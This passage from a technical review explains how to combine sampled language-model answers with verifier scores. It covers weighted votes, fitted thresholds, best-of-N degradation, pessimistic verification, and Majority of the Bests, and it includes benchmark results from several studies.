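$$L(a) = \sum_{i \,:\, a_i = a} \Big[\log q + \log f_1(r_i) - \log \frac{1-q}{m-1} - \log f_0(r_i)\Big] + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\log \frac{1-q}{m-1} + \log f_0(r_i)\Big].$$

The sum from 1 to $N$ is the same for every answer, so it cannot affect the choice. What remains is a weighted vote:

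$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i \,:\, a_i = a} w_i, \qquad w_i = \underbrace{\log \frac{f_1(r_i)}{f_0(r_i)}}_{\text{score term}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{q(m-1)}{1-q}}_{\text{generator term}}.$$

If the assumptions hold, no other rule with the same information can be right more often.

The generator term predates language models. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that votes between two options should have weight $\log[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the voter's accuracy, according to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). To combine answers from different language models, Ai, Pan and colleagues derived the version for any number of options in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025). Kuang and colleagues add the verifier's score.

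### Why a vote can count against its answer

The score term is negative whenever a score is more common among wrong candidates than among correct ones. If 2% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones score between 0.2 and 0.3, a score in that range has a score term of about $\log(0.02/0.10) = -1.61$. Few candidates that reach a correct answer score that low, so a large group of low scores for one answer is evidence against it. The raw weighted vote adds those scores to the answer's total, which is how ninety low-scoring wrong candidates beat ten high-scoring correct ones in the earlier example.

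The generator term is the same for every candidate answer to a question. It depends on how accurate the generator is and how many different answers it gives.

| Generator's accuracy $q$ | Generator term with 3 answers | Generator term with 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.15 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 2.08 | 3.58 |

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers, because two mistaken candidates are then less likely to agree by accident. The term also determines whether a low score makes the whole weight negative. With three answers, the candidate with a score term of −1.61 has a total weight of −0.92 if $q$ is 0.5, but +0.47 if $q$ is 0.8.

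The generator term is negative when $q$ is below $1/m$, that is, when the correct answer is less likely than each wrong one. In that case, if the scores carried no information, the best choice would be the answer with the fewest votes. This rule is hard to use because it requires knowing that $q$ is so low. It also holds only if all wrong answers are equally likely, and a real pool may contain many rare wrong answers.

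The formula becomes simpler if the verifier's score is calibrated on the question itself, so that a fraction $r$ of the question's candidates with score $r$ are correct. Bayes' rule then gives $f_1(r)/f_0(r) = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1-q}{q}$, and $q$ cancels:

$$w = \log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log(m-1).$$

This weight is zero at $r = 1/m$, so with three possible answers, a candidate with a 40% chance of being correct is evidence for its answer, even though it is more likely wrong than right. The generator's accuracy does not appear in the weight because a score calibrated on the question already reflects it.

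A negative weight on a low-scoring candidate differs from a negative weight on the verifier, such as the negative $\beta$ in a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, because the latter rewards low scores. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, interprets the result of Kuang and colleagues as a vote against the verifier and suggests, without testing, that correlated errors cause it. In the derivation above, negative weights follow the verifier's judgement and appear even when every assumption holds, so correlated errors are not needed to explain them.

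### Where the assumptions fail

Repeated runs on one fixed question are independent draws, so the main problem is the assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely. A generator that has learned something false makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.35, one wrong answer has 0.45, and two others have 0.10 each. The generator term is $\log(0.35 \times 3/0.65) = 0.48$, which is positive, so each vote raises its answer's score. The most common wrong answer's expected lead over the correct one then grows with each sample, unless the verifier's scores outweigh it.

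Ai and colleagues make wrong answers equally likely by randomly shuffling the labels of each question's options. This works for a single vote, but not for repeated votes by one generator. All its candidates answer the same question, so their mistakes still collect on one option, whatever its label. The paper states that majority vote is optimal for repeated samples from one model, but this requires votes to be independent given the correct label, and a shared misconception violates that condition.

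A generator's accuracy also varies from question to question. Shu tested four generators on mathematics and programming problems and measured correlations of 0.13 to 0.66 between the errors of candidates from the same generator. If the draws for each question are independent, these correlations arise because some questions are hard for every candidate. The theorem allows for this by using a separate $q$ for each question, but a rule with one fixed weighting does not. *Model Capability Dominates* estimates that with a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

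The assumption about the verifier is at least as doubtful. A verifier that misses a plausible mistake will probably give high scores to most candidates that contain it. The theorem counts ten such scores as ten separate pieces of evidence, even though they all come from the same misjudgement.

Finally, the correct answer may be missing from the pool. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on the same 150 questions with 16 candidates each. When the majority vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the candidates in only 43% of cases, so no choice of weights could have fixed the other 57%.

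### Three ways to estimate the weights

Outside a benchmark, $f_1$, $f_0$ and $q$ are unknown. Kuang and colleagues estimate the weights from a *calibration set*, which contains questions with known answers, the generator's candidate answers and the verifier's scores for those candidates. They compare three methods.

The most direct method estimates the densities. It first transforms each score with the logit function, $\text{logit}(r) = \log[r/(1-r)]$, which stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. It then places a small bump at each transformed score in the calibration set and averages the bumps, separately for correct candidates ($c = 1$) and wrong ones ($c = 0$):

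$$\hat f_c(r) = \frac{1}{n_c h} \sum_{i \,:\, c_i = c} K\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(r) - \text{logit}(r_i)}{h}\right).$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of candidates in the group, $K$ is the shape of the bump and $h$ is its width. This technique is called kernel density estimation. To estimate $q$ for a new question, the method takes each new candidate, finds the share of calibration candidates with similar scores that were correct, and averages these shares. The generator term therefore also comes from the verifier's scores.

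The other two methods skip the densities and assume a simple formula with one adjustable threshold $b$:

$$w_{\text{linear}}(r) = r - b, \qquad w_{\text{logit}}(r) = \text{logit}(r) - \text{logit}(b).$$

A score counts for an answer if it is above $b$ and against it if it is below. The experimenters tried a range of values for $b$ and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the calibration set. Linear weights with $b = 0$ give the raw weighted vote, and a negative $b$ moves the result towards majority vote. Logit weights have the same form as the simplified weight for a calibrated score, with $b$ in place of $1/m$, and they also approach majority vote as $b$ nears 0.

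The best $b$ was above zero for all five generators under both formulas, but only the result for linear weights is evidence that penalising low scores helps. The search for linear weights ran from −1 to 1, so it could have found a best value of zero or below. For logit weights, the search covered only values between 0 and 1, which made a positive $b$ inevitable. Kuang and colleagues take both results as proof that negative weights are necessary.

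### The eight candidates with logit weights

In the constructed example, logit weights with $b = 0.5$ give the correct answer, A. They also give A in the harder version, where every B candidate scores 0.60 and the raw weighted vote fails.

| Final answer | Logit, $b = 0.5$ | Logit, $b = 0.5$, B's scores 0.60 | Logit, $b = 0.6$ | Linear, $b = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.12 | 0.75 |
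| B | −3.41 | 1.62 | −5.03 | −0.80 |
| C | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.54 | 0.45 |

With logit weights, A wins both versions for any threshold between about 0.16 and 0.54. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 subtracts 0.41 from the weight of every vote. A's total falls three times as much as C's, so C wins. The result is also sensitive to the highest score. If candidate 8 scored 0.97 instead of 0.95, its weight at $b = 0.5$ would rise to 3.48 and C would beat A. Logit weights grow without limit as scores approach 1, whereas a linear weight cannot exceed $1 - b$.

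A threshold that is too high can also produce strange choices when every candidate scores badly. Suppose ten candidates give the same answer and each scores 0.4, while a single candidate gives a different answer and scores 0.3. With $b = 0.5$, the totals are −4.05 and −0.85, so the rule selects the second answer even though it has less support and a lower score.

### Tests on 35 pairs of models

Kuang and colleagues tested every combination of five generators and seven process reward models. The generators were Mistral-7B and two models each from the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. For each question, they applied every rule to the same candidates and scores.

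The larger experiment used the MATH benchmark's training questions, with 32 candidate answers per question. In each of three runs, the experimenters drew 1,000 calibration questions from a pool of 2,000 and tested on the questions outside the pool. For each of the five verifiers with detailed results, the table gives the accuracy averaged over the five generators. "Oracle" weights come from the theorem's formula, with the densities and $q$ estimated for each test question using the answer key.

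| Verifier | Majority vote | Best-of-32 | Raw weighted vote | Density estimate | Linear | Logit | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.5% | 57.6% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 60.2% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 60.2% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 59.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
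| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2% | 65.3% | 63.5% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 65.9% | 68.4% |

With Qwen-PRM-7B and Skywork, the two verifiers that did best on their own, the raw weighted vote scored 1.0 and 1.8 points below best-of-32, so combining the signals with unsuitable weights was worse than using the verifier alone. Logit weights scored 1.5 and 0.6 points above best-of-32.

Logit weights also beat the better of majority vote and best-of-32 in 19 of the 25 pairs in the table. They tied in one and lost in five, by at most 0.6 points. All six exceptions involved the weakest verifier, Qwen-PRM800K-7B, or the strongest, Skywork. Combining two signals helps less when one is much better than the other.

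Fitting the weights barely helped with Qwen-PRM800K-7B. This verifier's best-of-32 accuracy was 4.4 points below majority vote, and logit weights improved on the raw weighted vote by only 0.2 points. Adjusting a threshold cannot make a verifier's scores better at separating right candidates from wrong ones, though it can change how much those scores count.

The gain also varies widely between generators, which the averages don't show. With the other four verifiers, logit weights beat the raw weighted vote by 3.5 to 6.1 points on the two DeepSeek generators. On Mistral and the two Qwen generators, the difference ranged from −0.1 to 1.7 points. Someone using one of those three generators is likely to get a much smaller gain than the averages in the table.

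The table also contains an inconsistency. Majority vote ignores the verifier, so its accuracy should be the same in every row, but the Skywork row has 59.2% instead of 57.1%. The whole difference comes from two generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B, whose majority votes are each 5.2 points higher in that row. The final version of the paper does not explain this. These two generators may have had different candidates or test questions in the Skywork experiments, so comparing that row with the others is unsafe. Comparisons within the row lead to the same conclusion without the two generators, with averages of 62.3% for the raw weighted vote, 63.4% for best-of-32 and 64.5% for logit weights.

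The smaller experiment used MATH-500, with 112 candidates per question. Each run used 100 calibration questions from a pool of 200, and the 300 questions outside the pool were for testing. Here the majority-vote figures match across verifiers.

| Verifier | Majority vote | Best-of-112 | Raw weighted vote | Density estimate | Linear | Logit | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 53.3% | 48.3% | 54.1% | 53.9% | 54.1% | 54.0% | 59.2% |
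| Qwen-PRM-7B | 53.3% | 59.1% | 57.3% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 59.7% | 64.6% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 53.3% | 49.4% | 53.9% | 54.0% | 54.4% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 53.3% | 50.1% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 54.9% | 60.7% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 53.3% | 54.2% | 56.8% | 55.0% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 61.5% |

Logit weights again beat the better single signal with every verifier, by 0.6 to 2.9 points on average. They beat the raw weighted vote by 2.4 points with Qwen-PRM-7B and by less than one point with the two Llama verifiers and Skywork, but trailed it by 0.1 points with Qwen-PRM800K-7B. Some of these differences are too small to trust, since one question changes the score by a third of a point. The choice of calibration questions can also change accuracy by more than fitting improves it. With Skywork and DeepSeek-7B, logit weights averaged 58.6% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points across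 the three runs, while the raw weighted vote scored 60.3%.

As with votes weighted by P(True), the savings in computation look larger than the gains in accuracy. Averaged over all 35 pairs, logit weights matched the raw weighted vote with 37.1% of the computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH-500. On MATH, that is about 12 candidates per question instead of 32.

Kuang and colleagues calculate that the savings from fitting on 100 questions make up for the fitting itself after $100/0.787 \approx 127$ user queries. For MATH, with 1,000 calibration questions, the same calculation gives about 1,590 queries. Neither figure includes the cost of obtaining correct answers for the calibration set, which could be the main expense if experts have to write them.

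### Other subjects and another signal

Kuang and colleagues also tested the method outside mathematics, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator and VersaPRM as the verifier. The questions came from 11 subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with about 50 calibration and 100 test questions in each. With 16 candidates per question, average accuracy was 54.6% for majority vote, 57.0% for best-of-16, 57.7% for the raw weighted vote and 58.8% for logit weights. Logit weights beat the raw weighted vote in eight subjects and did worse in three.

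A threshold fitted on one subject also helped on the others, though by less. Logit weights fitted on one subject and tested on the other ten averaged 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for the raw weighted vote. They beat the raw vote whichever subject supplied the calibration questions. The density estimate transferred less well, averaging 57.0%. The generator and verifier stayed the same throughout, so these results show only that a threshold can transfer to new subjects.

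The same fitting procedure works on the generator's own confidence. In a test on MATH-500, P(True), the generator's probability that its own candidate is correct, replaced the verifier's scores. Choosing the candidate with the highest P(True) scored 36.7%. Majority vote and the raw weighted vote both scored 61.3%, and logit weights scored 62.0%, a gain of about two questions over voting.

### Why one set of weights is not enough

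The density estimate follows the theorem most closely, yet it usually did worse than the one-parameter formulas. To find out why, Kuang and colleagues replaced parts of it with values from the answer key. The averages below cover the same five verifiers as the tables above. They come from a run with slightly lower accuracies than the main MATH experiment, so only the differences between rows are informative.

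| Version of the density estimate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both terms estimated | 58.3% |
| True densities for each question, $q$ estimated | 61.1% |
| True $q$ for each question, densities estimated | 61.8% |
| Both from the answer key | 64.5% |

Errors in both terms reduce accuracy. The estimate of $q$ was off by more than 0.2 on average for most verifiers, which is enough to reverse the sign of the generator term. With four possible answers, for example, a true $q$ of 0.2 gives a term of −0.29, while an estimate of 0.4 gives +0.69.

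The density estimate also assumes that scores have the same distributions on every question, but real verifiers' scores do not. A verifier may score correct candidates around 0.9 on one question and around 0.4 on another, so a score of 0.5 can suggest a wrong answer on the first question and a correct one on the second. To check this explanation, the experimenters generated artificial scores from one fixed distribution for correct candidates and another for wrong ones. The density estimate then averaged 57.1%, ahead of logit weights at 55.8% and the raw weighted vote at 54.9%. The theorem's weights therefore work well when its assumption about scores holds.

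The oracle results overstate the possible gain from better weights. The oracle fits its densities to the same labelled candidates that it then weighs, so information about the correct answer leaks into the weights. A realistic method would have to predict the right weights for a new question without labels. Kuang and colleagues tried to train a model to do this, but it fitted the data poorly and did not generalise to new questions.

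Larger calibration sets improved accuracy further, but labelled questions can be scarce. One way to handle a small set is to make the weights cautious. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) does this for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. A judge that was right on $c$ of $n$ labelled items gets the weight

$$\log\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}.$$

A judge with 4 correct verdicts out of 5 gets a weight of 0.92, while one with 80 out of 100 gets 1.35, although both were right 80% of the time. A judge with no labelled items gets zero.

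Other methods reduce the need for labels by using agreement between models. Ai and colleagues estimate each model's accuracy from correlations between the models' answers. Weaver, one of four methods compared in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), learns weights from the voting patterns of several verifiers on labelled and unlabelled examples. It assumes that each verifier is better than chance. Neither method applies directly to a system with one generator and one verifier, because there is no third source to compare them with.

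Fitted weights are also specific to one generator and verifier. The best threshold differed between generators even with the same formula, and the shape of the oracle weights varied with both generator and verifier. A developer who replaces either model should therefore refit the weights. They should probably also refit them after changing the sampling temperature or the method of combining step scores into one number, since either change can shift the distribution of scores.

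## Protecting against a lone high-scoring wrong answer

In the eight-candidate example, candidate 8 wins under best-of-N although no other candidate gives the same answer, and it loses only narrowly under logit weights. Larger pools contain more candidates like this one. Pessimistic verification, Majority of the Bests and gating all guard against them by checking the verifier's highest-scoring candidate against the support for each answer.

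### Why more candidates can make best-of-N worse

A verifier's score is a candidate's true quality plus some error, and the candidate with the highest score tends to have a large positive error. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score then overstates the quality by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.14 for 8 candidates and 0.32 for 1,000. Liang and Kawaguchi (2026) show in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* that the expected largest error among $n$ candidates grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

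This overestimation is harmful when wrong candidates have more variable scores than correct ones. By itself it does no harm, because it raises the top scores of both. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze this effect for normally distributed scores, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for correct candidates and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for wrong ones.

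With two candidates, best-of-N is right with probability $q^2 + 2q(1-q)P$, where $q$ is the generator's accuracy and $P$ is the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. This is higher than $q$ whenever $P$ is above one half, which only requires $\mu_c > \mu_w$. With many candidates, the highest of $n$ scores is about $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, so the standard deviation eventually matters more than the mean. If $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at around $n^*$ candidates, where

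$$\sqrt{2 \ln n^*} = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}.$$

For example, if correct candidates' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong candidates' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, the wrong group takes the lead at about 260 candidates. If the wrong group's standard deviation is 1.5, it takes the lead at about 7. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores how rare correct candidates are, and when they are rare, the wrong group takes the lead with fewer candidates.

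Real verifiers often meet these conditions. Yano and colleagues took 10,000 saved candidates for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs and scored them with six verifiers. Correct candidates had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more, the pattern that makes accuracy rise and then fall. Even when correct candidates tend to get the highest scores, best-of-N's error rate falls only as a power of $N$, while the chance of having no correct candidate falls exponentially.

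Yano and colleagues limit the problem by stopping sampling early. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to a question's scores, treat the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stop once the number of candidates exceeds the estimated $n^*$. The method needs no labelled questions. With the verifier most affected by the problem, it beat ordinary best-of-N on the datasets where more samples lowered accuracy, but did not improve accuracy on the others.

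The problem doesn't depend on normal distributions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the verifier's error on the returned candidate using only its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the generator's typical output. Best-of-N can return a text $y$ only if $y$ is among the $N$ draws, which has a probability of at most $N\,p(y \mid x)$. The mean squared error on the returned candidate is therefore at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and its average absolute error is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. A verifier that is typically off by 0.05 could thus be off by 0.5 on average on the candidate it picks from 100.

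The full bound on best-of-N's shortfall has one term that shrinks with more candidates and another that grows as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which the shortfall grows at about this rate. These worst cases don't show how often best-of-N degrades in practice.

Their remedy applies the principle of *pessimism*, which means trusting an estimate less when it is more uncertain. Instead of always taking the top candidate, the method draws one at random with a probability proportional to

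$$w(y) = \max\left(0, \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and $\lambda$ is chosen so that the weights average 1. On the eight candidates, $\beta = 0.15$ gives $\lambda = 0.5$, and the method returns A 62.5% of the time and C 37.5% of the time. The weights are proportional to the earlier linear weights with a threshold of 0.5, except that negative weights become zero. For a fixed $\beta$, the method's guarantee holds however large $N$ becomes. It also works for essays and other outputs that have no final answer to match. If answers do match, however, support offers a more direct check.

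### Pessimistic verification

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, give each answer its mean verifier score minus a penalty for thin support. With one score per candidate, the rule is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \left[\bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}\right],$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the answer's mean score, $n_a$ its support and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. Setting $\alpha = 0$ selects the answer with the highest mean score, whatever its support. A very large $\alpha$ gives majority vote, because the answer with the most votes has the smallest penalty.

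The eight candidates show the range in between. Here $\ln 8 = 2.08$.

| Final answer | Mean score | Support | Penalty at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.75 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.95 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

A wins for any $\alpha$ between about 0.38 and 4.3. C wins below that range, and B wins above it. A also wins in the harder version, where every B candidate scores 0.60, because B's result rises only to 0.39.

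The idea comes from the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Shi and Jin treat each distinct answer as a machine and each verdict as one play. An average over a few plays is unreliable, so a cautious player ranks machines by a *lower confidence bound*, a value that the true average is unlikely to fall below. For $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1, a textbook bound subtracts $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ from the observed mean, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. Shi and Jin's penalty has no square root, so it shrinks faster as support grows. It is best understood as a penalty inspired by such bounds, in which $\alpha$ is a setting to tune rather than a confidence level.

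The penalty also grows with the size of the pool. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a lone candidate loses 0.52 points in a pool of 8, 0.87 in a pool of 32 and 1.21 in a pool of 128. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a lone candidate with a perfect score in the largest pool would lose to any answer with eleven or more votes, even if the verifier gave every one of those votes a zero. An $\alpha$ that suits small pools can therefore leave the verifier's scores with almost no effect on whether rare answers are chosen in large ones.

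### Heimdall's results

Shi and Jin designed the rule for Heimdall, a verifier that ends its written reasoning with a verdict of 1 or 0. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They left out problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, because a verifier could judge those solutions by the problem's difficulty without finding any mistake. On AIME 2024, single verdicts were right 94.5% of the time, up from 62.5% before training. They also used AIME 2024 to choose the final version of the verifier, so AIME 2025 is the fairer test. On AIME 2025, a majority vote over many verdicts was right about 96% of the time.

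Because verdicts vary from run to run, Heimdall judges each candidate $M$ times. The penalty then becomes $\alpha \ln(NM)/(n_a M + 1)$, and the experiments used $\alpha = 0.1$.

The main generator was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which got 54.2% on AIME 2025 with one sample. Majority vote levelled off at about 70% as the pool grew. Pessimistic verification reached 83.3% with 256 candidates and 64 verdicts on each, or 16,384 verdicts per question. Choosing a correct candidate whenever the pool contained one would have scored 93.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the generator and a smaller budget, pessimistic verification reached 93.0%.

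Shi and Jin also compared pessimistic verification with choosing the single candidate with the highest average verdict. Pessimistic verification did better when each candidate had few verdicts, which they attribute to the penalty. Its advantage shrank with more verdicts but grew again in large pools, which they attribute to averaging over candidates with the same answer. The small size of the penalty supports the second explanation. With 256 candidates and 64 verdicts each, the penalty on a lone answer is only about 0.015, so it can have decided only very close cases.

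A penalty this small doesn't fully account for how much less informative 64 verdicts on one candidate are than verdicts on 64 different candidates. A verifier that misunderstands a solution may do so every time. Shi and Jin found that the errors left after many verdicts came from biases that further verdicts could not remove.

Four of the 30 questions had only one correct solution among the 256. Heimdall selected that solution for one question and missed it for the other three, which involved spatial reasoning. Those three questions account for the whole gap between 83.3% and 93.3%. The penalty was too small to explain the misses, but support alone can't distinguish a lone correct answer from a lone wrong one, so a larger $\alpha$ would have made these correct answers even harder to select.

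### A small verifier for a large generator

Montgomery and colleagues tested the same penalty with a verifier that needs much less compute, the 1.5-billion-parameter outcome scorer described earlier. To train it, they sampled solutions from ten models to 32,000 mathematics problems and kept the 11,420 problems that had both right and wrong solutions. The verifier reads only the final written solution, not the long reasoning before it. A second version that also read the reasoning did worse with every selection rule.

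The generator was again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and it produced 32 candidates per question. LiveBench Math contains competition-style problems, and GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry, which the verifier was not trained on.

| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate (pass@1) | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
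| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Both combined rules beat majority vote and the verifier alone on all four benchmarks, by 0.8 to 2.5 points over the better of the two. Adding the verifier's scores helped even where the verifier alone did worse than majority vote. On AIME 2025, best-of-32, which uses only the verifier's scores, scored 5.8 points below majority vote, while pessimistic verification, one of the combined rules, scored 2.5 points above it.

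The penalty adds only −0.1 to 0.6 points to the raw weighted vote. The published margins of error are at most 0.6 points, but they cover only the random choice of 32 candidates from a larger pool, not the choice of questions. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, more than the whole gain over majority vote. The GPQA result may be more convincing because it comes from a larger set of questions in subjects outside the verifier's training.

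Montgomery and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 after testing different values on problems held out from training. Accuracy peaked near 0.5 for pools of 4 to 32 candidates and declined slowly at higher values. They attribute Heimdall's lower setting of 0.1 to its stronger verifier and repeated verdicts, which justify relying more on the scores.

As the pool on AIME 2024 grew from 2 to 128 candidates, the combined rules stayed 2.2 to 5.6 points ahead of majority vote, while best-of-N levelled off and then fell. They also stayed ahead with generators of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Part of the advantage in very small pools comes from breaking ties, since majority vote can only guess between two candidates that disagree. With four candidates, the combined rules scored 79.7%, 3.7 points above majority vote. *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, apparently an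 earlier version of the study, reports the same 79.7% but a lead of only 2.2 points.

All of these gains require only 2% extra arithmetic, and scoring 32 candidates took very little time in tests on a single Nvidia H100 processor.

| Step, for 32 candidates per question | Time |
|---|---|
| Generating the candidates | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring them with the small verifier | 1.7 seconds |
| Judging each one twice with Heimdall | 3,424 seconds |

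At an equal budget, a system with the small verifier can therefore consider many more candidates. Montgomery and colleagues report that it beat Heimdall by as much as 15.3 points on AIME 2025, with 13.8 minutes per question. By their timings, that is enough for about 16 candidates with the small verifier, but only about two with Heimdall judging each one twice. The result is better evidence of the value of extra candidates than of the quality of the two verifiers.

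Heimdall does better with larger budgets. In its most efficient setting, which judges each candidate twice, it came out ahead above $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations or 22.5 minutes per question. That many operations are enough for about 34 candidates with the small verifier, or eight or nine with Heimdall. With only one verdict per candidate, Heimdall never caught up within the 128 candidates tested. These thresholds apply to one generator and one benchmark, and they don't settle whether verification is worth the compute more generally.

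### Majority of the Bests

Rakhsha and colleagues start from the observation that best-of-N is itself a random procedure, since a fresh pool for the same question may have a different winner. Suppose that near the top of the scale, a correct candidate is $c$ times as likely as a wrong one to exceed any given score. As $N$ grows, best-of-N's chance of being right then approaches

$$\frac{c\,q}{1 - q + c\,q}.$$

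With $q = 0.3$ and $c = 3$, the limit is 56%, so adding more candidates cannot make the choice reliable. The correct answer is still the most likely winner, so a method that could identify the most likely winner would always be right. Such questions are common. In a test on 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, best-of-64 had a 10% to 90% chance of success on about 175.

Running best-of-N many times on fresh pools would reveal the most likely winner, but at great expense. Majority of the Bests reuses one pool instead:

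1. Draw $m$ candidates at random from the pool of $N$, allowing repeats.
2. Record the final answer of the draw's highest-scoring candidate.
3. Repeat many times, and return the answer that wins most often.

This is a form of *bootstrapping*, a statistical technique that estimates how a result would vary by resampling the data. The software doesn't need to carry out the draws, because the winning chances have an exact formula. If $k$ is a candidate's rank by score, with 1 for the lowest and $N$ for the highest, it wins a draw with probability

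$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m.$$

The first term is the chance that nothing in the draw ranks above the candidate, and the second removes the draws in which the candidate is missing. The results below add up these chances for each answer in the eight-candidate example.

| Final answer | $m = 1$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 4$ | $m = 5$ | $m = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 37.5% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 48.2% | 34.0% |
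| B | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| C | 12.5% | 23.4% | 41.4% | 48.7% | 65.6% |

With $m = 1$, the method is majority vote. As $m$ grows, C wins a larger share of draws because candidate 8 wins every draw in which it appears. But C can't win most small draws, because they usually leave out candidate 8. Only the order of the scores counts, so raising candidate 8's score from 0.95 to 0.99 would change nothing. Setting every B score to 0.60 would not change the result either.

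The usual choice in bootstrapping, $m = N$, fails because the top candidate appears in at least 63% of the draws, so its answer always wins and the method reduces to best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the estimate of each answer's chance of winning under best-of-$m$ becomes accurate if $m$ grows with $N$ but more slowly. The simple rule $m = \sqrt{N}$, rounded down, meets this condition and gives 11 for 128 candidates.

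They also propose an adaptive rule that needs no labelled questions. It tries a series of sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and picks the point where the answers' chances of winning change least from one size to the next. In the example, the sizes are 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2. The chances change least between 4 and 3, and A wins with both. In the experiments, the two rules gave similar accuracy, close to that of the best size found in hindsight.

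The main experiments combined five benchmarks, three generators of 3 to 9 billion parameters and two outcome scorers, with 128 candidates per question. The table shows the adaptive rule's results for the generator Qwen2.5-3B with the outcome scorer GRM.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Best-of-128 | Weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 66.40% | 63.95% | 67.45% | 69.95% |
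| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 65.60% | 66.10% | 64.35% | 69.30% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 52.50% | 49.00% | 53.10% | 56.45% |
| GSM8K | 80.40% | 80.95% | 81.25% | 82.85% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.20% | 77.70% | 54.90% | 77.40% |

Majority of the Bests beat both majority vote and best-of-128 in 23 of the 30 combinations. It tied with the better of them in two and lost to it in five, by at most 0.9 points. All five losses were on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, where best-of-128 was already strong. The paper's count of 25 improvements over best-of-N seems to include two ties.

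The comparison with the weighted vote is less clear. Majority of the Bests beat it in 27 of the 30 combinations, but some of these wins are weak evidence of a better method. On CommonsenseQA with GRM, the weighted vote fell as low as 36%, against 76% for majority vote, probably because GRM can give negative scores, which lower an answer's total. With Skywork, a newer outcome scorer, the weighted vote won five of 15 combinations, by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Majority of the Bests still beat the better single signal in 14 of those 15.

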